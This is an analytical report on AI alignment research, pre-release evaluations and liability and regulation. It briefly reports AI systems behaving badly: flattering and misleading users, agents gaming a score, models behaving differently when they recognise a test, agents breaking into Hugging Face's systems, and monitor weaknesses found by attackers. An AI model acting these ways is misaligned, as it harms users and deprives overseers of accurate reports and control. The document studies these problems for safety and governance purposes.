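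The most detailed figures come from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents could train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. A version with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measures what the fixes cost. Chen did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used as agents.

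| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
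| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

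For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions, and a second AI system checked their code.

Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

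closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

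Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Most of the gains also appeared in conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model in adversarial situations. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

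Chen and colleagues put an agent's use of Claude at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost just under $1,000 per failure, not counting the graphics processors. The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

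The fixes reduced performance more than Anthropic's summary suggests with its claim that they worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues tested each model on 300 multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts that checked whether it followed instructions exactly. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases and mathematics scores in seven, though the fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination.

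These methods still passed because the tests were too small to detect modest losses reliably. A method failed only if its score was clearly below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Any one of the falls could be noise, but noise would be unlikely to lower all ten scores. This inference is somewhat weaker because some of the ten started from the same model and so shared an original score. A developer selling an assistant might consider a ten-point loss in following instructions serious.

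The evidence on delay comes from a separate trial on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5, working as the agent, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained about 2,400 examples, while Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers ranked by preference. But the agent was optimising for the same type of Petri audit that produced the 65 percent, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment before the trial.

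These savings all depend on good tests being built first. Chen and colleagues inspected each benchmark by hand and found that improving a model on a single benchmark did not fix its behavior in other situations. New or rare failures may have no benchmark, and some may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, which would make every attempt at a fix slow. The agents also needed supervision. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Automation may therefore shift part of the development tax from finding fixes to building tests and watching the agents. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

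### Where the argument holds

The argument is strong where no fix exists. In 2018, persuasion or punishment might have kept Uber's test cars off the road, but it could not have produced a car that recognised every pedestrian. Only research can add a safe version to the developer's options. The results from Chen and colleagues make this more plausible for failures that researchers can already measure, but the prospects for other failures are less clear. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argued that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work, but that the task changes if those systems might be scheming, or hiding aims of their own. The first fix for a hard problem may also cost more than the developer wants to pay.

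Where a fix exists but is costly, making it cheaper helps only if *T* falls below *L* for the developer in question. A large company with a reputation to protect might accept a tax that a small rival would refuse. Developers may also adopt fixes without any change in *T*. The crash in Tempe, rather than any advance in research, seems to have persuaded Uber to adopt fixes it could have made before. Even when research cuts the cost, a developer may use the saving to release sooner or take on riskier projects, which would cancel some of the benefit.

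The argument is weakest where the flaw helps to sell the product, as flattery may. The customers that an honest chatbot loses belong in *T*, but a better training method can't win them back, because they value the flaw itself. Carlsmith's temptations then don't apply equally to both systems, since the unsafe behaviour brings in some of the profit. The capability tests that Chen and colleagues used covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but didn't measure whether people would still choose the model. Sycophancy was also hard to reduce, and in two runs with the full set of research tools, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

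Defenders of alignment research can answer that fewer flaws are profitable than one might think. Carlsmith gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that seemed to know a lot of basic medicine but was hard to use for medical advice because its training had taught it to predict text, not to help people. Better alignment therefore made commercial sense. Reducing flattery could also make commercial sense if users eventually notice that flattering models give them bad advice, but this depends on what users reward, which experiments on selection can test.

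Shah and colleagues make a more modest claim about structural risks, writing that better alignment techniques "will at least improve our ability to implement solutions". For example, if a regulator required chatbots to stop flattering people, cheaper techniques would make it harder for companies to argue that complying would ruin them. But a developer that profits from flattery would still need regulators, courts or customers to give it a reason to use the technique.

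## The case for evaluations: making flaws visible before release

Managers won't use even a cheap fix if they don't believe their product needs one. Supporters of evaluations argue that companies release many flawed systems because they lack evidence of the flaws. A few testers have misgivings, or a warning sits in somebody's inbox, while the people who could delay the release see mostly encouraging numbers. Supporters think that showing those people a good measurement of the flaw would change some decisions, even without a new fix or a new law.

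The 2025 update to GPT-4o fits this diagnosis well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company began releasing the update on 24 April and started to withdraw it four days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the launch, OpenAI had run prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

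None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. Managers therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable data, and they relied on the data. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call". This is the company's own account, and a missing test is a less embarrassing explanation for it than a commercial motive would be. Still, managers would probably have found a bad sycophancy score harder to overrule than a few people's impressions.

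### Who needs the evidence

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes a general version of the argument. Its 21 contributors included Dafoe, who had co-written the 2019 article on structural risk, and Christiano. The paper argues that developers should test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. Developers would use the results to make decisions about training, release and security, and would share their findings with outsiders.

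The developer's own managers are the most immediate audience for evaluation results. Robbie Miller's warning reached Uber's executives before the Tempe crash, but the company's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan setting a limit on incidents. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a safety evaluation team independent of the people building the model and reporting directly to the company's leaders. They also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a firm release date, since a promise makes a bad result harder to act on.

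Outsiders need evidence because they can't see inside the company. Shevlane and colleagues imagined regulators using reports of worrying results to keep lists of high-risk or banned training methods. Courts can use test results to establish what a company knew and when. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". Those incidents had already happened, whereas a test result could let a court or regulator act earlier. Insurers could charge more to cover a worse model, but only if someone had scored the competing models on the same test. Customers have a similar problem with flattery, which is hard to tell from good service in a few conversations.

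Evaluation results can also inform rival companies. A developer may be willing to delay a flawed model but fear that its competitors won't do the same, and results checked by outsiders could reassure it. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers promptly tell each other about alignment problems, so that nobody repeats a training method that caused one. They were more cautious about sharing capability results, which can reveal that a competitor is ahead and tempt others to rush.

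### When a result changes a decision

A test can change a release only if someone measures the flaw, the result reaches a person with the power to act, and the company has set a threshold in advance. Without a threshold, managers who want to launch can usually find another number that looks better. In April 2025, the testers' impressions reached the decision makers at OpenAI, but nobody had measured the flaw or agreed on a threshold for it.

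A company can also measure a flaw carefully and release the model anyway. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. After withdrawing the update, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and users liked the model. The promise gives testers a stronger case with managers, but it sets no threshold for blocking a release. Later releases will show whether developers keep such promises.

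Setting the threshold is harder for some flaws than others. A company can link a dangerous capability to a specific attack, but there is no obvious acceptable level of flattery. One workable rule is that a new version must flatter users no more than the version it replaces. If the test is imprecise, though, flattery can still build up over several updates. For example, if the test can't reliably detect a change smaller than five points, five updates that each make the model four points worse could all pass, leaving the model 20 points worse. Comparing every version with one fixed reference would catch this.

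### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Testing can leave a developer worse off, because knowingly shipping a flaw may cost more in court than shipping one the developer never looked for. Suppose a system has a certain flaw with probability *p*, and a test costing *c* would reliably find it. As before, *T* is the alignment tax, which here is the lowest cost of avoiding shipping the flaw. Let *U* be the developer's expected loss from shipping the flaw undiscovered, and *K* its expected loss from shipping it knowingly.

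Without the test, the developer expects to lose *p* × *U*. With the test, it expects to lose *c*, plus *p* times the smaller of *T* and *K*, since it will choose the cheaper option once it knows. Testing therefore pays only if:

*p* × (*U* − min(*T*, *K*)) > *c*

Suppose that an undiscovered flaw costs the developer $3 million (*U*), fixing the flaw costs $5 million (*T*) and knowingly shipping it costs $10 million (*K*). A developer that found the flaw would fix it, because fixing it costs less than knowingly shipping it. But the developer would rather not find the flaw, because leaving it undiscovered costs even less. It would therefore turn down even a free test, although the test would protect the public.

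If knowing about a flaw didn't change the loss, so that *K* equalled *U*, a free test could never hurt the developer. The problem comes from the extra penalty for knowing, which exists for good reasons. Alignment researchers could help by cutting *T* to $2 million, because the developer would then gain from a cheap enough test. Cheaper fixes therefore also give companies a reason to look for flaws. Legislators and courts could raise *U* by holding companies responsible for flaws they should have found. An outsider could also run the test, so that the developer no longer decides whether it happens.

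Little direct evidence shows how often companies reason this way, partly because a decision not to look leaves few records. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that a test was missing but doesn't show that anyone avoided it. A later dispute concerns what staff may tell outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may never hear about some flaws that staff know about.

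### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a system. In an ordinary review, the person who objects has to show that the release is dangerous, as OpenAI's testers in effect had to. Shah and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe. In practice, the argument has to show that the system is safe enough for a particular use. If nobody has run a relevant test, the argument has a gap, and the company can't use its ignorance to justify the release. In the calculation above, the developer can no longer ship untested and risk only *U*.

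Shah and colleagues describe two types of safety case for misuse. An inability case is the argument that a model below their capability threshold can't cause the harm, while a red-teamed case relies on testers' attempts to break the safeguards of a model above the threshold. Real attackers may put in far more effort than testers, so the company can compensate by showing testers exactly how the safeguards work or by weakening the safeguards during the test. These tests measure how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues concede that more research is needed to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

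A developer could write a safety case about flattery in the same way. The main claim might be that an update flatters users no more than a fixed reference model. Supporting claims could cover single questions, long conversations and users in distress, each with its own test results. Someone checking the GPT-4o evidence against this list would have seen that all three results were missing.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and decides what it must prove. A case limited to misuse could be sound and still omit flattery. Outside review helps. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI's principles of September 2026 allow outsiders to assess its safety cases for training, internal use and public release.

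METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has already done similar work on Anthropic's risk reports. One section of the February 2026 report covered the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on evidence from a previous review, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. Outside scrutiny can therefore change what a developer claims, but here it came about three months after the model's release.

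### How far to trust the tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a model aware of its situation might do this. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when researchers test a system or a group of systems than when they test a single model.

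Evaluators can respond by relying less on how a model behaves in tests and more on its training data, the internal activity behind its answers and records of its everyday use. They can also keep some tests private so that developers can't train a model to pass them, the way Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests.

When a model hides its behaviour, it interferes more with finding unknown flaws than with documenting known ones. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within about two days of completing the release, just by watching ordinary use. Hidden behaviour becomes a problem again when a developer tries to fix the flaw, because the model may have learned to stop flattering users only in conversations that look like tests.

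Tests can create selection pressure for flaws they don't detect. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models, of which 60 are safe and pass a test, 30 are unsafe and fail it, and 10 are unsafe but pass. Discarding the failures cuts the unsafe share from 40 percent to about 14 percent, but the test can't detect the 10 unsafe models that remain. If the developer keeps using the training methods that produced the surviving models, the test may catch fewer of its later failures. Shevlane and colleagues considered this pressure weaker than the pressure from training directly on the test, but they worried that over the long run it could favour methods that produce deceptive models.

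Their programme also leaves out much of what is at issue here because, like Google DeepMind's later plan, it excludes structural risks and harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently. Shevlane and colleagues explained that testing a model reveals less about structural risks because those depend on factors outside the model. A test can show that a chatbot flatters people, but not whether users would switch to a rival if it stopped. Running the same test on successive models from several companies could at least show whether flattery was spreading.

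### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues said the supply of independent auditors was underdeveloped and called on governments to require outside audits of highly capable models. Governments have mostly let the companies decide who gets access. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

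In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

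Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The stated aim was to close the gap between what a company understands about its systems and what evaluators do. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms as stronger than those Anthropic had sought earlier, when it and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction.

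Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI announced its evaluators a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

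| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main terms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with office space and internal access; no customer data or model architecture | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions | Mowshowitz |
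| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within agreed access | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | ITPro, Mother Jones |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Mowshowitz |

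Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on what evaluators could learn from staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

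Access to staff matters a great deal for learning about known flaws, because staff often discuss them only in conversation. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's unusual agreement with OpenAI lets it publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. This makes it harder for OpenAI to deny a flaw quietly, though readers may never learn what the flaw was.

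METR has already published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October and one in November. In October it also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Most of this work concerns severe risks, so evaluators could still miss an ordinary flaw such as flattery.

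The arrangements improve measurement and share results outside the company, but the terms described so far cover access and publication, not the power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before Apollo's own agreement, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Evaluators also have a reason to be tactful because the company can decline to renew their invitation, a reason that a legal requirement would remove.

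### Technical or governance work

Designing a test that a model can't recognise is technical work, but deciding who may run it, who sees the result and what score blocks a release is governance. Shevlane and colleagues presented evaluation as "critical governance infrastructure". The classification affects what counts as success. OpenAI's early tests for hallucination and deception succeeded as technical work if they measured those flaws accurately, but they achieved little as governance if no result could stop a launch.

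The reason a developer releases a flawed system also affects which harms evaluation researchers can claim as their responsibility. Better measurement alone can prevent harm when managers would act on the evidence, which is plausible for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI withdrew it within days. When no fix exists, a good test can still persuade a developer to withhold the system or limit its use. When a fix exists but costs too much, the result has to reach a regulator, court, insurer or customer who can make releasing the flaw more expensive. If the flaw attracts users, managers may already know roughly how much it earns, and measuring the harm more precisely gives them no new reason to remove it.

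## The case for governance: changing what developers gain and lose

A company may know about a flaw, have a fix for it, and release the system anyway because the flawed version makes more money. Supporters of governance propose to change that calculation. As before, a developer ships an unsafe system when *T*, the cost of making the system safe, is greater than *L*, what the developer expects to lose by not doing so. Alignment research lowers *T*. Laws and agreements mostly raise *L*, and some remove the option of shipping.

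### Recklessness as the default

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) expected "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" of AI by people who ignore the harm to others. He considered this the default for any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless governments regulate it. He compared existential risk (the "x-risk" in his title), meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, to climate change. He argued that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little of that risk in return for a large personal benefit.

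Krueger thought both standard labels mislead. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, when the people responsible should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a villain whose technology did exactly what he wanted. Krueger objected mainly to offering these as the only two choices. The post explains why companies would gain from being reckless but gives no cases, so it can't show how often they are reckless in practice.

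Several AI safety researchers replied that Krueger had misread the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which is how he thought industrial accidents usually happen. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that dropping "structural" would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

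Another reader proposed "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger doubted that it would help, because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. He also feared that arguments about developers' psychology would distract people from the properties of the AI system. He objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, since people also use it when they break a plate.

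Much of this dispute is about connotations. Byrnes wanted one word for every case in which an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however negligent they were. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. Each could have adopted the other's terms without changing their view of what to do. Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories, because two countries' AI systems could wipe out humanity in a war while each did what its own generals had asked.

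Byrnes and Krueger also disagreed about remedies, which clearer terms would not have settled. Byrnes wanted researchers to write a "manual", a technical plan that a team could follow to build AGI without causing an unintended catastrophe. Krueger answered that people who coordinated well could decline to build dangerous systems, and that an agreement never to build AGI would be easier to reach than an agreement to wait until it was safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put AGI off forever, and thought a delay would only postpone the need for the manual. Another commenter, David Johnston, argued that reducing structural risk mainly means working out which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them, which would make alignment at most a means to that end.

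The choice of words can still matter in court. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI's answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the product. A court that accepted this description might award the family less, or nothing.

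### Liability for a known flaw

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying raises *L* before the company releases anything. American law gives injured people several kinds of claim. The details vary by state, as does how much it matters what the developer knew.

| Claim | What the injured person must show | Does the developer's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
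| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | It helps, but showing that the developer should have known can be enough |
| Recklessness | The developer consciously disregarded a serious risk | Yes, the claim depends on it |
| Product defect | The design, manufacture or warnings made the product unreasonably dangerous | Often not for a bad design, though it can show that the developer could have given a warning |

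The best-known test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 ruling about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Let *r* be the probability that a flaw causes harm, and *H* the size of that harm to everyone affected. Shipping the flaw is then negligent when:

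*T* < *r* × *H*

If a developer always had to pay in full, *L* would equal *r* × *H*, and a developer that cared only about money would make the fix in exactly these cases. In practice, many victims never sue, can't prove what caused their injury, or settle for less. If a flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm, the expected harm is $10 million, so a $5 million fix is worth making. But if victims recover only a fifth of their losses on average, *L* is $2 million, less than the cost of the fix, and the developer ships the flaw.

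Evidence that the developer knew about the flaw can close this gap. Many states allow punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety. In this example, raising every award to five times the normal amount would bring *L* back to $10 million. But a heavier penalty for knowing about a flaw gives developers a reason not to test for it. Product liability reduces this problem where a company has to pay for a defective design whether or not it knew of the defect.

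In *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, Field (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued to a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. They made a similar argument in California, calling ChatGPT a dynamic online service. If judges agree, injured people will have to rely more on claims such as negligence, where they must show what the company knew or should have known.

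### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, comes closest to alleging a known flaw with an available fix. She died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. They allege negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. They say GPT-4o gave her a schedule for cutting her anti-seizure drug to zero in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors.

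According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint relies on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family's lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". If the comparison holds, it shows that a fix was feasible, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew the model was giving such advice. A firm limit could also block some useful answers, and more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since discontinued the model.

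Eight states are using consumer protection law instead. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that their suits all allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The complaints also present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged, and cite whistleblowers as a reason the company should have known about the dangers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This approach suits known flaws because it compares what a company told the public with what its staff understood. But a company might satisfy such a law by advertising more honestly, without fixing the flaw.

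Two groups of lawsuits concern what OpenAI knew about a dangerous user. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account the previous June, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it judged that the case fell below its threshold for notifying the police, and that it had no duty to notify them. In the suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

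| Lawsuits | Court | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users and families, including the Wans | California state courts, many in one coordinated proceeding | No ruling on the Wans' allegations |
| Eight state attorneys general | Each state's own courts | Filed on 14 October |
| Tumbler Ridge, 41 suits | Federal court in California | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; a hearing on 17 December will consider moving the case to Canada |
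| Florida State University | Federal court in Florida | OpenAI has asked for dismissal of the amended suits |

*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) dates the Florida request to late November. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, still describes whether the law can hold the company responsible as an open question. Until courts decide, developers can only guess at the value of *L*.

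### Regulation before anyone is hurt

A regulator can act before anyone is harmed. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

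These powers can apply to a flaw that the developer already knows about. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines by their large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer that found such a risk and released the model without adequate safeguards would breach that duty even if nobody had yet been harmed. Because the duty covers only large-scale risks, a chatbot that is merely too agreeable probably wouldn't qualify. Flattery that changed the behaviour of very large numbers of people might, since the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation among four risks that its signatories must examine.

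New York came close to directly banning the release of models that developers know are dangerous. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model (one of the most advanced) if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and instead requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer can be penalized for lying about a catastrophic flaw, but it can still release the model if it describes the risks honestly.

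Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which could reveal a flaw that a developer has kept quiet. Their effect depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan could approve a model with a known flaw that the plan doesn't mention.

The federal government has mostly avoided new rules. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force will report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which means by around the start of February 2027.

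### When careful companies can cooperate

Selection pressure makes it harder for a company to be careful, even if it would prefer to be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that if being first is valuable, a company that spends less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives the rivals a reason to spend less too. Everyone may end up in roughly the same position as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this requires at least a moderate advantage from being first, and that late entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research.

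They modelled the choice as a game between two companies, each deciding whether to develop responsibly. Let *p* be the first company's confidence that its rival will be careful. It gains *a* if both are careful and *b* if it is careful alone. It gains *c* if it cuts corners alone and *d* if both do. Being careful is the better choice for it when:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

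Suppose the payoffs to the first company, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | *a* = 10 | *b* = 0 |
| Company cuts corners | *c* = 12 | *d* = 4 |

Being careful is worth 10*p*, and cutting corners is worth 8*p* + 4, which is always more. The company therefore cuts corners even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, although each would get 10 if both were careful and only 4 if both cut corners. If the law adds an expected penalty of $3 million for cutting corners, that choice is worth 8*p* + 1, so the company is careful whenever it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will be. With an expected penalty above $4 million, it is careful whatever it expects the rival to do.

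The formula contains Askell and colleagues' five conditions for cooperation. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (*p*), gain more from all being careful (*a*), lose less by being careful alone (*b*), gain less by exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and do worse when everyone cuts corners (*d*). Liability and regulation affect *c* and *d*. Companies can improve the other three themselves by correcting false beliefs about each other, sharing safety research and opening their work to oversight. Close competition makes all this harder, because a small saving on safety may then decide who leads.

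In the model, companies choose to cut corners. Askell and colleagues noted that a company might instead fail to foresee the effects of spending little on safety, and that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. A promise to be careful may therefore do little to prevent harms that nobody chose unless there is some way to check that it is being kept.

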